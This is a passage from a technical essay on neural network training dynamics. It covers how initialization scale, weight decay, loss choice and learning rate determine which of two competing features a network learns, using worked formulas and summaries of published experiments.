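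### Whether the losing feature is learned later

When path 1 has finished growing on its own, a₁b₁ = s₁. Substituting this into the equation for path 2 while that path is still small gives it a new growth rate:

s₂ − r·s₁.

If s₂ exceeds r·s₁, path 2 keeps growing exponentially, but more slowly, and the network also learns the second feature. If s₂ is less than r·s₁, path 2 shrinks.

The condition can be rewritten for signals of different sizes. Let m = 2ρ − 1, so that s = c·m as before. If r is the correlation between the two features, ignoring their sizes, the new rate is c₂·(m₂ − r·m₁). Its sign does not depend on c₁ or c₂. So in this network, availability affects which feature is learned first and how long the other takes, but the second feature is eventually learned if and only if it predicts something that the first does not.

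In the earlier near-tie, shape was always right, while colour was right on 90% of images but had a signal 1.2 times as large. The formula gives colour a 44% chance of being learned first at σ = 0.01, and 33% at σ = 10⁻⁶. The correlation between the two features is 0.8. If shape comes first, colour's growth rate drops to 1.2 × (0.8 − 0.8 × 1) = 0, so the network stops learning colour. If colour comes first, shape's growth rate drops from 1 to 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. Shape's remaining growth then takes almost three times as long, but the network still learns shape, and the weights on colour slowly shrink towards zero. The seed therefore affects the order of learning but not the final network, as long as training doesn't stop too soon.

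When both features are always right, r = 1 and m₁ = m₂ = 1, so the remaining rate is zero whichever feature is learned first, and a flip is permanent. The losing path stays at the size it had when the error reached zero. In a linear network, the flip formula therefore predicts the trained network's choice only when the features are exactly redundant or training ends early. Flips that would be temporary in a linear network are more likely to last in a ReLU network, which can also fit individual examples.

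How early is too early depends on the overlap. If both paths start at the same size, the ratio of the two learning times is roughly

t₂/t₁ = 1 + (s₁ − s₂)/(s₂ − r·s₁),

and σ cancels here too. Suppose s₁ = 0.5 and s₂ = 0.45, with signals of size 1. Uncorrelated features are learned almost together, with t₂ about 1.1 times t₁. The ratio is 1.25 at r = 0.5 and 2 at r = 0.8. At r = 0.89 it is 11, and from r = 0.9 the second feature is never learned.

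### The first feature learned may not be the most useful

This race also occurs in systems that combine two kinds of input, or *modalities*, such as video and sound. A common design gives each modality its own encoder (a subnetwork that turns raw input into features) and combines the results only at the last layer. With one encoder layer and no nonlinearity, this is the two-path network with many input numbers in each path. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (Fernando, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) discusses an earlier analysis of that case. A network whose weights start near zero first fits one modality while the weights of the other stay almost zero, and it learns the other later. The statistics of the data determine which modality comes first, and this need not be the one that reduces the error more. The earlier analysis called this effect "superficial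 modality preference". In the toy example that Fernando and colleagues trained, learning the first modality reduced the error less than learning the second.

In the two-path formulas, the growth rate c·m sets the order in which features are learned, but a feature alone can reduce the error (defined with a factor of one half) by m²/2, which does not depend on signal size. Suppose sound has signal size 2 and is right on 80% of examples, while video has signal size 1 and is right on 95%. Then sound grows at 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and video at 0.9, an advantage of 33% for sound. Learning sound lowers the error from 0.50 to 0.32, whereas learning video first would have lowered it to about 0.10. If the two are wrong independently of each other, r = 0.54, and video's rate falls to 0.58 after the network has learned sound. The network learns video about one and a half times as late as sound, which brings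 the error down to 0.09. In the final network, sound's contribution has dropped from 0.60 to 0.16, and video contributes 0.81.

Stopping training in the middle would leave a network that uses only the worse sensor. Fernando and colleagues worry about this in control systems such as robots, where an estimator that relies on one sensor becomes brittle when that sensor fails. They give each modality its own small predictor and add a term to the training objective that penalizes whichever modality is furthest from its best achievable error. The lagging encoder then receives a larger gradient while its weights are still small, which raises s₂ for as long as feature 2 is behind. They report more balanced performance on standard multimodal benchmarks than earlier balancing methods gave.

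### When neurons are free to combine features

In the two-path network, no neuron can read both colour and shape. If that restriction is removed and the network stays linear, the two features no longer race. *Neural networks* (2023), a review running from the perceptron to deep networks, summarizes exact solutions showing that a deep linear network learns the correlations between inputs and outputs one mode at a time. A mode pairs one direction in the input with one direction in the output, and a direction can mix several features. With a single output there is only one mode, and its input direction is (s₁, s₂). The network therefore learns colour and shape, at rates of 0.96 and 1, together and in nearly equal proportions on every seed. The seed's influence shrinks as σ shrinks, and no seed makes one feature exclude the other.

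The theory of Kunin and colleagues covers both situations and some nonlinear ones. It applies to two-layer networks that start from very small weights. At any moment a neuron is either dormant, with weights too small to affect the output, or active. Each dormant neuron has a *utility*, which is the average product of its output and the current error, and the utility plays the part of the growth rate. Training alternates between two steps:

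1. The dormant neurons change direction so as to increase their utility, each without affecting the others, and their weights grow at a rate set by that utility. This continues until one of them becomes large enough to be active.
2. The active neurons together reduce the error as far as they can. The new, smaller error defines a new utility for the neurons that are still dormant, and the cycle repeats.

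Step 2 can also push an active neuron back to dormancy, as happens to colour once the network has learned shape. Kunin and colleagues prove that this procedure matches gradient descent with small steps for *diagonal* linear networks, which have one path per input, in the limit as the starting weights go to zero. They assume that every path starts at the same size, so the data alone determine the order of learning. The flip formula agrees in that limit because, for any δ above zero, σ^δ goes to zero with σ.

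Their main nonlinear case is modular addition, in which a network receives two numbers and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by p. The hidden neurons square their input. Each number is encoded as a rotated copy of one fixed pattern of length p, and the features are the cosine waves that make up the pattern. The network learns the waves in decreasing order of strength. With p = 20, 18 neurons and three waves of strength 10, 5 and 2.5, the simulated training followed this order, and the two-step procedure closely predicted its timing.

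The maximum utility grows with the cube of a wave's strength, so a wave twice as strong has eight times the growth rate. The formula for one neuron per path, which would still give flips on 8% of seeds at q = 3, does not apply here because a neuron isn't tied to one wave. Kunin and colleagues show that the utility at the start of training has local maxima only at the strongest wave. Almost every neuron therefore drifts towards that wave whatever its starting direction, given enough time before it becomes active.

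According to this theory, the number of local maxima matters as much as δ. A network with small starting weights and one best direction for its neurons will learn the same features on nearly every seed. If colour and shape have separate maxima, the starting direction determines which one a neuron approaches, and the race between neurons determines which feature the network learns first. Separate encoders create separate maxima by construction. ReLU units can create them too, because each unit responds to only some of the inputs and two units can come to specialize in different ones. The theory cannot yet predict whether a particular image network has separate maxima for colour and shape. It covers only two-layer networks, it has not been proven in general to match gradient descent, and Kunin and colleagues note that real loss curves do not always show the steps it predicts.

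## How a small difference makes a network use only one feature

The race between two paths decides which feature supplies more of the output, but that feature's share can be anywhere from just over half to all of it. At an exact tie, two-layer paths grow by the same factor, so their weights keep their starting ratio, and each path contributes the square of its weight. With Gaussian starting weights, the leading feature supplies more than 85% of the output on half of the seeds, less than 60% on about one seed in eight, and more than 99% on about another one in eight.

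A third layer makes the outcome much more lopsided. When the features are tied and each path has three equal weights, 1/u₁ − 1/u₂ stays constant as the weights grow. If the paths start at 0.00101 and 0.001, the first ends near 1 and the second near 0.09. Each path contributes the cube of its weight to the output, so the first supplies more than 99.9% of it. With two layers, the same 1% difference in starting weights would have given the first path 50.5%. In general, when the weights grow by a factor of G, a small relative imbalance grows by a factor of G^(q−2), where q is the growth order.

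### When one feature removes the other's training signal

These calculations use the squared error. Most classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss, which penalizes a network according to how little probability it gives to the right answer. With two classes, an answer y of +1 or −1 and an output f, this loss is log(1 + e^(−yf)). The signal that an example sends back to the weights is proportional to

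1 / (1 + e^(yf)).

The signal is 0.5 when the output is zero, 0.018 when yf = 4 (98% confidence) and 0.0003 when yf = 8. If colour alone brings every image to yf = 4, shape's growth rate falls to 1/28 of its starting value, even though shape still predicts the answer just as well.

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect *gradient starvation*. They analysed a two-layer ReLU network on a class in which every example contains feature 1 and only a share p also contains feature 2. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either one is proof of membership. Training stops when the network reaches a chosen confidence on every example of the class. For an input that contains only feature 2, they proved that the network's confidence is at most

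1 / (1 + e^(−pL)),

where L is the log-odds of the chosen confidence. If training stops at 99.99% and a tenth of the examples contain feature 2, the bound is 72%. If one in a hundred does, it is 52%, barely better than a coin toss.

The proof shows that feature 1's weight grows at least 1/p times as fast as the other weight, because it receives a signal from every example, and the signal from examples that contain both features weakens as feature 1 improves. The theorem needs strong assumptions. The hidden units must separate the classes from the start, and in the basic version feature 1's weight must also start at least 1/p times as large as the other weight.

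Tachet des Combes and colleagues also trained a standard deep network on photographs of cats and dogs after brightening the dogs and darkening the cats. The network correctly classified every test image altered in the same way, but only 43.2% of the unaltered ones, which is below chance. They attribute this to frequency, since every training image carries the brightness cue while any one detail of an animal is rarer. Brightness is also very easy to extract, so the experiment can't separate the effects of frequency and availability.

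Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) isolated the effect in *Gradient Starvation* by training a network with 500 hidden ReLU units to separate two classes of points in a plane. The classes form interlocking crescents, known as "two moons". In one arrangement, no straight line separates the crescents, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a line could separate the classes by a margin of 0.1, the network relied on the horizontal coordinate alone and drew its boundary very close to the points. The curved boundary did not return with longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalization (which rescales the activations in each batch), the Adam optimizer or a different architecture.

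Their theory covers very wide networks in the lazy regime. It defines a feature as a direction in the space of the network's gradients, and the feature's strength as the corresponding singular value. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if strengthening feature 1 lowers the trained network's response to feature 2. They proved that this happens whenever two features are slightly coupled and differ in strength. In a demonstration with two examples, they held the second feature's strength at 2 and raised the first's from 2 to 6, and the response to the first feature rose while the response to the second fell.

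This definition of a feature differs from the one used for colour and shape so far. The theorem applies to features that partly overlap, as the two coordinates of the crescents do. If colour and shape agree on every training image, a linear network's gradients contain only one direction, a mixture of the two, and there is no second direction to compare it with.

### Penalizing large outputs

Pezeshki and colleagues propose a remedy called *spectral decoupling*, which replaces the usual weight-decay penalty on the squared weights in the loss with a penalty on the squared output, (λ/2)·f². When colour already classifies an image correctly, the network can lower its loss further by becoming more confident in colour or by learning shape. More confidence in colour also enlarges the outputs on all the other images that colour already classifies correctly, which increases the penalty. In their lazy-regime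 equations, the penalty removes the coupling between the features entirely.

On the crescents, the penalty restored a curved boundary with a larger margin. They show this as a picture of the boundary averaged over ten runs, without a score. Three image experiments give numbers, each the mean accuracy over ten runs:

| Test | Cross-entropy alone | With the output penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, colour cue reversed | 23.7% | 68.4% |
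| Hair colour in CelebA, worst-performing group | 40.4% | 83.2% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, altered to cause errors | 30.1% | 67.7% |

On the coloured digits, the penalty made the network learn shape in addition to colour. When the test images contained colour but no digit, both the ordinary and the penalized network scored 9.4%, so both had learned colour, which indicated the wrong label in this test. The ordinary network was almost completely confident in its wrong answers, and the penalized network was less so. When the images also contained a digit, the penalized network's lower confidence in colour let the digit's shape determine its answer.

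It is less clear how much of this would carry over to a real project. Pezeshki and colleagues tuned every method in the digit experiment on the test images, and they say the result should count only as a probe. Colour matched the label on 80% of the images in one half of the training data and on 90% in the other, while label noise limited shape to 75%. The penalized network's training accuracy was 70.0%, lower than colour alone would have given. The network was following shape, the less predictive feature, where the two disagreed, and a developer without the test images would have had little reason to choose that setting. The best time to switch on the penalty, step 450, was also when ordinary overfitting began, which might serve as a guide. On CelebA they used a variant with four tuned constants, and average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%.

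The two-path network predicts that the penalty doesn't help the losing feature when the two features are exactly redundant. The penalty depends only on the output, so it slows both paths by the same factor, as the shrinking error did in the previous section, and can't change which one is ahead. The penalty can help on the crescents because the points differ from one another. The horizontal coordinate gives a small output for points near the boundary and a large one for points far away, and the network needs the vertical coordinate to even out these outputs.

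### When a tie is unstable

Weight decay shrinks every weight at a rate λ times its size. For two exactly redundant features with equal signals, paths of q equal weights then follow

du₁/dt = e·s·u₁^(q−1) − λ·u₁

and the same equation for u₂, where e is the fraction of the error that remains. Dividing each equation by its weight and subtracting gives

d ln(u₁/u₂)/dt = e·s·(u₁^(q−2) − u₂^(q−2)).

For q = 2 the right-hand side is zero. Two-layer paths keep the ratio they started with, with or without weight decay. For larger q, suppose training has brought both paths to the same size u, where growth and decay cancel, so that e·s·u^(q−2) = λ. Now let u₁ = u(1 + x) and u₂ = u(1 − x), where x is a small imbalance. To first order,

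dx/dt = (q − 2)·λ·x.

The balanced state is unstable, and a small imbalance grows faster when the path is deeper or the weight decay is stronger. This growth is still slow by the standards of training. With q = 3, λ = 0.0005 and a learning rate of 0.1, a 1% imbalance needs roughly 92,000 steps to become a complete preference for one feature. When paths start small, the factor G^(q−2) from the growth phase has usually determined which feature the network uses long before then.

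*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) gives a formula that explains the difference between two layers and three. In a linear network with L layers, weight decay amounts to a penalty on each feature's contribution w proportional to w^(2/L). With two layers, the penalty is proportional to w, so the total is the same however the output is split between two redundant features. With three layers, it is proportional to w^(2/3), and an even split is penalized 26% more than using only one feature.

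In the two-layer case, the feature with the larger signal needs less weight to produce the same output, so weight decay favours it whatever the seed. If the network has come to rely on the weaker feature, the stronger one regrows at rate λδ. With δ = 0.1 and the settings above, growing tenfold takes about 460,000 steps, so although the network would eventually switch to the stronger feature, training will probably end first.

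Disagreement between the features has the opposite effect and stabilizes the tie. Suppose their correlation is r, slightly below 1, and each is right equally often. For signals of average square 1, the rate at which an imbalance grows becomes

μ = (q − 2)·λ − q·(1 − r)·u^(2q−2).

The second term measures the benefit of averaging two features that make different mistakes. For q = 3 and λ = 0.0005, it outweighs the first when colour and shape disagree on more than about one image in 5,000. Training may not reach a tie even when the tie is stable. If the features disagree on one image in 200 and colour has already grown to full size, a shape path with weights below about 0.05 shrinks to zero.

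Ersoy and Wiesner observed such a trap in a three-layer linear network trained on data with two features of strength 0.9 and 0.8. The network learned both features in about 10 epochs (passes through the data) when it started from random weights, but it took about 5,500 epochs to learn the second when it started from a checkpoint that used only the first. Noise from the small batches eventually pushed it over the barrier. The logarithm of the waiting time rose in proportion to batch size divided by learning rate, as theory predicts for an escape driven by noise. The two features were not redundant, and the researchers placed the network in the trap deliberately.

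### The pitchfork and its two thresholds

Physicists describe a balanced state that loses its stability with an equation called the imperfect pitchfork:

dx/dt = μ·x − x³ + h.

Here x is the imbalance between the features, μ is the amplification (the rate at which a small imbalance grows), and h is the advantage, expressed as a constant push towards the favoured feature. The cubic term stops the growth. When h = 0, x returns to zero if μ is negative. If μ is positive, zero is unstable and x settles at +√μ or −√μ. A plot of these resting points against μ looks like a pitchfork, hence the name. A nonzero h makes the pitchfork "imperfect" by bending it towards one side.

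Two different thresholds for h follow from the equation, and they answer different questions. As h increases, the unstable point moves from zero towards the unfavoured resting point. They meet and vanish when

h = 2·μ^(3/2) / (3√3).

Beyond this value only the favoured outcome exists, and the network reaches it from any starting point. But a network that starts near balance doesn't need so large a push. For small h the unstable point lies at about x = −h/μ, and the favoured feature wins if the starting imbalance lies above it. Suppose the starting imbalance is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σₓ. (This is a spread between seeds, and not the initialization scale σ.) The flip probability is then Φ(−h/(μσₓ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and it falls to 1% at

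h ≈ 2.33·μ·σₓ.

For μ = 1 and σₓ = 0.01, the favoured feature wins on 99% of seeds when h is 0.023, about a sixteenth of the 0.385 needed to eliminate the alternative. The smaller value is enough when training starts from fresh random weights. The larger one matters when training continues from a checkpoint that already relies on the wrong feature, because the starting imbalance is then neither small nor random.

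The three-layer path fits this equation near the tie. A relative advantage δ in growth rate adds a push h = λδ/2, and μ = (q − 2)λ, so weight decay cancels and the required advantage is

δ ≈ 4.65·(q − 2)·σₓ.

If the starting imbalance typically varies by 5% between seeds, a three-layer path needs an advantage of about 23%. The formula assumes that σₓ is small, but σₓ is far from small in the previous section's example, where a single Gaussian draw per path led to a 64-fold ratio.

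The match fails far from the tie. In a path of three or more layers, once a losing feature's size is near zero, weight decay holds it at zero, however large δ is. The unfavoured outcome therefore never disappears, and this model has no counterpart to the first threshold. A δ of 5 would make flips rare if the starting weights fell in a narrow range, but it would not restore the favoured feature in a network that had already lost it.

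### Crossing the unstable point slowly

So far μ has been constant, but it can change sign during training. If a developer gradually filters out the images on which colour and shape disagree, r rises towards 1, and a tie that was stable becomes unstable. In the simplest model, μ increases at a steady speed v, so that μ = vt, and the small batches give x random pushes that add variance ε per unit of time.

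While μ is negative, the network forgets its starting imbalance. Near the crossing, x is small, the cubic term is negligible, and the remaining linear equation has an exact solution. The constant push h moves x by an amount proportional to h·√(2π/v), and the random pushes spread it with a variance proportional to ε·√(π/v). Dividing the shift by the square root of the variance gives the probability that the favoured side wins:

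Φ(√2·h·(π/v)^(1/4) / √ε).

The advantage needed grows with the fourth root of the speed v because the choice forms during a window of length about 1/√v around the crossing. The effect of the push h accumulates in proportion to the window's length, but random pushes partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of that length. A passage 16 times slower has a window 4 times as long and halves the advantage needed. With v = 0.01 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the favoured side needs an h of at least 0.00039 to win 99% of runs, and 0.00020 at a sixteenth of that speed. A smaller change in the noise has the same effect. If ε is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, the scaling that Ersoy and Wiesner use, a batch 4 times as large also halves the required h.

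Hanggi, Moss and McClintock (1986), in *Branch selectivity at a pitchfork bifurcation in the presence of noise*, studied how a system selects a branch at such a crossing under noise and a small bias while a parameter changes linearly in time. For the unbiased case, Berglund and Gentz (2000), in *Pathwise description of dynamic pitchfork bifurcations with additive noise*, proved that until shortly after the crossing the paths stay within a region whose width is the noise level divided by the quarter power of the sweep speed. The variance above gives the same scaling. They also showed that most paths then leave within a limited time and stay close to the corresponding noise-free solution. *Stochastic calculus*, which treats the same equation, adds that noise removes the dependence on initial conditions if the sweep is slow enough, and that a path rarely crosses back once it has chosen a branch.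 In a network that passed through such a crossing, the data seed would decide a near-tie and the weight seed would hardly matter.

In simulations of cells and neural circuits that settle into one of two states, a bias towards one state has more influence when conditions change slowly. In *Speed-Dependent Cellular Decision Making in Nonequilibrium Genetic Circuits*, slower sweeps raised the probability of one outcome over the other, while a temporary asymmetry between the signals had no effect when sweeps were fast. *Asymmetry in Erythroid-Myeloid Differentiation Switch and the Role of Timing* reports 10,000 simulated runs of a biased pitchfork bifurcation, in which faster crossing made many runs end in the unfavoured state. In the model of visual cortex in *Direction-selective motion discrimination by traveling waves in visual cortex*, the favoured population of neurons always won if the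 stimulus increased slowly from zero, but could lose if the stimulus appeared suddenly.

None of these systems learns by gradient descent, and the slow-passage formula is untested on a network that chooses between two features. The formula also requires a tie that is stable at first. Redundant features in a two-path network have no initial stable period, because from the first step μ is zero with two layers and positive with more. The starting weights matter for these features, and the flip formulas of the previous section apply.

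### A pitchfork in a probe

The most direct search for a pitchfork in neural networks is by Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, a preprint. Yang attaches a *probe* to a network: a small statistical model that reads the network's internal activations and has no influence on its training. The probe describes the activations as a mixture of K round clusters, all with the same precision β (the inverse of their variance). At first all the cluster centres sit together at the mean of the activations. Yang shows that this state becomes unstable when β exceeds

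β_c = 1 / (largest variance of the activations in any direction).

When β exceeds β_c, the centres move apart along the direction of largest variance, and their separation follows the pitchfork equation with μ = β − β_c and h = 0.

The "lottery" of the title comes from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-express a language model's activations as combinations of a few learned directions, called atoms. Yang trained them for 20,000 steps on activations from one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, and scored each atom by its *purity*. Yang took the 100 words or word fragments that activate the atom most strongly and computed the share that belong to their most common part of speech. Up to about step 200, an atom's purity had essentially no relation to its final purity. At step 1,000, the rank correlation between the two was 0.41, averaged over three seeds. The purest tenth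 of atoms at that step ended with an average purity of 0.82, and the least pure tenth ended with 0.47. An atom with no preference for any part of speech would score 0.22.

This is good evidence that part of an atom's later character appears early, but weaker evidence that its character is settled early, since a rank correlation of 0.41 accounts for about a sixth of the variation in rank. The correlation was only 0.49 at step 2,154 and reached 0.88 at step 10,000, so Yang does not claim that the lottery is complete at 5% of training.

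In small transformers learning modular arithmetic, the probe's β passed β_c after about 37 steps, but with the standard weight decay the networks began to answer unseen problems correctly only after about 8,900. Without weight decay, β crossed just as early, but none of the three networks generalized within 50,000 steps. Yang interprets the delay as a slow escape from a state that is already unstable, which resembles the slow growth of an imbalance at rate (q − 2)λ. Another possibility is that the crossing describes the probe and is a poor guide to what the network learns.

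Neither experiment involves a choice between two predictive features. An autoencoder learns to reproduce activations, with no label that colour and shape could both predict, and its atoms can represent many properties at once. Purity measures how cleanly an atom follows a part of speech, and it is compared between early and late atoms of the same run, so it gives no flip probability. The probe gives none either, because its cluster centres are interchangeable. Initialization noise and the cubic terms of the equation decide which centre goes where, but no side is favoured, so no outcome counts as a flip. The experiments therefore contain no advantage h whose required size could be measured.

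## Choosing the initialization scale and the learning rate

A developer who can't change the training data can still affect the race between features by changing the initialization scale σ or the learning rate η, which multiplies every step of gradient descent. According to the flip formula, smaller starting weights lower the required advantage in a two-layer network. But the formula assumes the weights start small and grow a great deal. Large starting weights change both how a network learns and how the seed affects it.

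### Why some networks have a fixed kernel

Take a single path with weights a and b, write w = ab for its contribution, and let the signal have an average square of 1. The equations for a and b then combine into

dw/dt = (a² + b²)·(s − w).

The bracket is the remaining error, and a² + b² sets how fast the path learns from it. We call a² + b² the path's *kernel strength* because it is the path's share of the neural tangent kernel.

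Suppose both weights start at 0.01 and their product w has to reach 1. The kernel strength then grows from 0.0002 to 2, so the path ends up responding 10,000 times faster to the same error. Training in which the kernel changes this much is called the rich regime.

Now suppose that a starts at 0.00001 and b at 10. The product is still 0.0001, so the path's starting output is the same as before. But a only has to reach 0.1 for w to equal 1, and the kernel strength rises only from 100 to 100.02. In this lazy regime, the kernel barely changes, so w approaches its final value along an exponential curve, without the long plateau.

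A large overall scale has the same effect when many neurons serve each feature. Suppose 1,000 neurons serve colour, with weights of size about 1, and are paired so that their outputs cancel at the start. The squares in the kernel strength don't cancel, and they add up to about 2,000. Changing the output by 1 then requires each weight to move by only about 0.0005, which hardly alters the kernel. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, describe an earlier, general version of this argument, in which multiplying a network's output by a large enough factor makes training lazy if that output is zero at the start. They add that networks scaled up in this way often do worse on test data.

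### The balance between layers

The two examples above start with the same output and differ only in how the weights divide it between the layers. With small steps, the difference D = b² − a² stays constant throughout training, because a² and b² always change by the same amount. The kernel strength can therefore be written as

a² + b² = √(D² + 4w²).

If D is zero, the kernel strength is 2w and grows with the path's contribution. If D is much larger than the final w, the kernel strength stays close to D. Kunin and colleagues solve this model exactly for a hidden neuron with many inputs and a separate learning rate for each layer. The constant is then η_a·b² − η_b·a², so raising the first layer's learning rate acts like enlarging the second layer's weights.

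*From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) extends the exact solutions to two-layer linear networks with several inputs and outputs, provided that D is the same for every hidden unit. For uncorrelated inputs, the solution contains an exponential rate of √(s² + D²/4) for a feature with growth rate s. Suppose two features have growth rates of 1.1 and 1. At D = 0 their exponential rates differ by 10%, but at D = 10 they are 5.12 and 5.10, a difference of 0.4%. The network then learns both features at almost the same time, so neither can finish early and reduce the error that drives the other's growth. LeCun initialization, a standard scheme, approximately satisfies the condition on D in very wide networks.

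In a ReLU network, the direction of a neuron's input weights determines which inputs activate it. Kunin and colleagues call an initialization *upstream* if the later layer has larger weights, so that the earlier layer learns faster, and *downstream* in the opposite case. In a downstream initialization, the large input weights barely turn. Each neuron responds to the same inputs and changes only how strongly it responds, so the kernel stays fixed, at least at first. In an upstream initialization, the small input weights turn quickly, changing which inputs each neuron responds to before the network's output has changed much. The same imbalance that makes a linear network lazy can therefore make a ReLU network learn new features faster. When Kunin and colleagues trained a wide ReLU network to imitate a narrow one, the test loss was lowest with a small overall scale and an upstream initialization.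 They did not measure which of two competing features different seeds would learn.

### What each regime does with two features

Suppose two features are always right and have signals of size c₁ and c₂, and let e be the fraction of the error that remains. Path i's contribution to the output grows at a rate of e·cᵢ² times its kernel strength. In the lazy regime the kernel strengths are constant, so the ratio of the two contributions stays fixed throughout training. If the kernel strengths are equal, this ratio is c₁²/c₂² = (1 + δ)², so a feature with a 10% advantage supplies 55% of the output.

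The same 10% advantage has a larger effect in the rich regime. If both paths start with weights of exactly σ, the stronger feature supplies 71% of the final output at σ = 0.01 and 93% at σ = 10⁻⁶. Kunin and colleagues cite a related result for diagonal linear networks. Among the solutions that fit the training data, lazy training finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, which uses both features. Rich training from vanishingly small weights finds the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which uses only the feature with the larger signal.

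Rich training magnifies real advantages, and once the paths have three or more layers, it also magnifies accidental differences between their starting weights. The 1% difference that gave one of two tied three-layer paths nearly all of the output in rich training gives it only 51% in the lazy regime, where the kernel strength of a three-layer path depends on the fourth power of its weights.

In rich training, two-layer paths only preserve an accidental difference in starting weights. Such a difference affects lazy training too, because a path with larger starting weights has a stronger kernel. Lazy networks vary little between seeds mainly because each feature's kernel strength is a sum over many neurons. A developer can also remove the variation directly by using tiny first-layer weights and second-layer weights of equal size with random signs. Both features then have the same kernel strength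 on every seed, and in a linear network the seed has almost no effect on what the network learns.

This steadiness has two drawbacks. First, the margin is small. With δ = 0.04, shape supplies 52% of the output and colour 48%, so the two nearly cancel on a blue square. Shape wins on almost every seed, but a slight change in the image could reverse the answer. Second, the kernel may favour the wrong feature. If the architecture gives colour four times the kernel strength of shape, colour wins on every seed, so retraining with a new one won't help.

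### Solutions that share pathways grow faster

*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) studies a race between two solutions that both fit the training data perfectly, though only one works on new inputs. The network is linear apart from gates, which the researchers set by hand to turn connections on or off for each input. Shared hidden layers connect M groups of input units to M groups of output units, and the network must pass information from a given input group to a given output group. During training, each input group appears with only k of the M output groups.

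The network can learn a separate pathway for every trained pair, or it can translate all the inputs into one shared code and read every output from that code. Only the shared code works for pairs that were not in the training data.

The shared solution learns faster because a weight's gradient is the sum of the signals from all the pairs that use that weight. A separate pathway receives a signal from one pair, while the shared hidden layer receives signals from all k·M trained pairs. If we assume the layers settle into balance, the shared pathway's growth rate is k√M times that of a separate one, or about 13 times for M = 10 and k = 4.

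In simulations with M = 10, the shared solution won reliably once each input group was trained with about 40% of the output groups (k = 4). These paths have growth order 3, and the ratio k√M is about 13, which lies between the two earlier estimates for three-layer paths, 5.4 and 64. I would not read much into this match, because Saxe and colleagues found the same 40% threshold in tasks made from CIFAR-10 photographs with M = 40 and from handwritten digits with M = 100, where k√M is about 100 and 400. The growth rate alone therefore can't explain where the threshold lies.

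The network learned the trained pairs at every scale of starting weights tested. With small starting weights, an item produced nearly the same hidden activity whichever input group it arrived through, and the network handled untrained pairs correctly. With large starting weights, the random starting connections persisted, each input group kept its own representation, and the network failed on untrained pairs. Results on the image tasks depended on scale in the same way. Small starting weights helped here because the solution that generalizes was also the faster one to learn. If a shortcut had been faster, small weights would have favoured it instead.

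### Small steps leave the race unchanged

If every step uses the whole training set, the learning rate mostly sets how many steps the race between features takes. Halving it doubles the number of steps but leaves the path of the weights almost unchanged. Finite steps slightly reduce the faster feature's advantage. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies a weight with growth rate 1 by 1.1 and a weight with growth rate 1.1 by 1.11, so the effective advantage is ln 1.11 / ln 1.1 − 1, or 9.5% instead of 10%.

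Small batches make the growth uneven, and a larger learning rate leaves fewer steps over which the unevenness can average out. In the two-layer path model, the logarithm of a weight's size varies between runs by about

ν·√(η·ln(1/σ) / (s·n)),

where n is the batch size and ν is the standard deviation of xy between training examples. For a feature that is right on 90% of the images, with η = 0.1, n = 128 and σ = 10⁻⁶, this is a variation of about 7%. The random starting weights of two paths often differ by a factor of two or more, so noise of this size would rarely change the winner. If a feature is always right and its signal always has the same size, xy never varies and the noise disappears.

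### Noise that keeps a network from memorizing

Gradient noise can have a much larger effect in a ReLU network, because it can temporarily prevent the network from learning one kind of feature. Li, Wei and Ma (2019) proved this in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate* for a data set with two kinds of pattern. A linear classifier can separate the classes using the *noisy pattern*, but this pattern varies so much that learning it well takes many examples. The *memorizable pattern* has only a few variants, so a network can learn it from few examples, but only if some neurons switch on and off at exactly the right places.

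At a large learning rate, the noise keeps switching neurons on and off. The network can't keep the arrangement of active neurons that the memorizable pattern requires, so it learns the noisy pattern from all the examples that contain it. When the rate drops, it learns the memorizable pattern from the examples that contain only that pattern. A network trained at a small rate from the start learns the memorizable pattern first. This removes the error on every example that contains both patterns, so the network learns the noisy pattern only from the few examples that lack the memorizable one. This effect is called gradient starvation, and the learning rate determines which pattern the network learns from only some of its examples.

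The proof covers two-layer networks with Gaussian noise added to the gradients to imitate batch noise. In its main version, each pattern has its own hidden units. Li and colleagues tested the idea by adding a 7×7-pixel patch that encoded the class to CIFAR-10 photographs. About 20% of the training images were ordinary photographs, 16% showed only the patch and 64% showed both. They trained a WideResNet16 image network either at a learning rate of 0.004 throughout, or at 0.1 for the first 30 epochs and 0.004 afterwards. On photographs without a patch, the network trained at 0.004 throughout reached 69.9% accuracy, and the one that started at 0.1 reached 87.6%.

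Large initial rates help on ordinary photographs too, but that doesn't account for the whole gap. Without patches, training on all the photographs gave 83% accuracy at the small rate and 90% at the large rate, while training on only a fifth of them gave 65% and 76%. The small-rate network in the patch experiment therefore performed as though it had learned mostly from the fifth of the images without a patch, while the large-rate one used most of the photographs. Adding noise before each activation function, and reducing it over time, raised the small-rate network's score to 81.4%, which supports the explanation based on noise. However, Li and colleagues had to tune the patch to make the two rates treat it differently, because networks would have relied on a stronger patch at both rates and on a weaker one at neither.

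Their analysis also connects the learning rate η to the initialization scale σ. With weight decay λ and noise of standard deviation τ in every gradient, the random part of each weight settles at a size of about τ·√(η/(2λ)), regardless of its initial size. If real noise acted like this, a large learning rate could remove much of the benefit of starting from σ = 10⁻⁶. In the two-path model, however, the noise is proportional to the weight, so it can't enlarge tiny weights this way.

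*How Does Learning Rate Decay Help Modern Neural Networks?* (2019) attributes the benefit of a large initial learning rate to the network not memorizing noisy data. In its experiments on a data set with simple and complex patterns, a large initial rate did little more than speed up training when there was no noise. When the data set contained 10% noise, the large rate kept the network from memorizing the noisy examples, and the network learned the complex patterns better. Both explanations depend on the network having something to memorize.

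### Learning rates and spurious features

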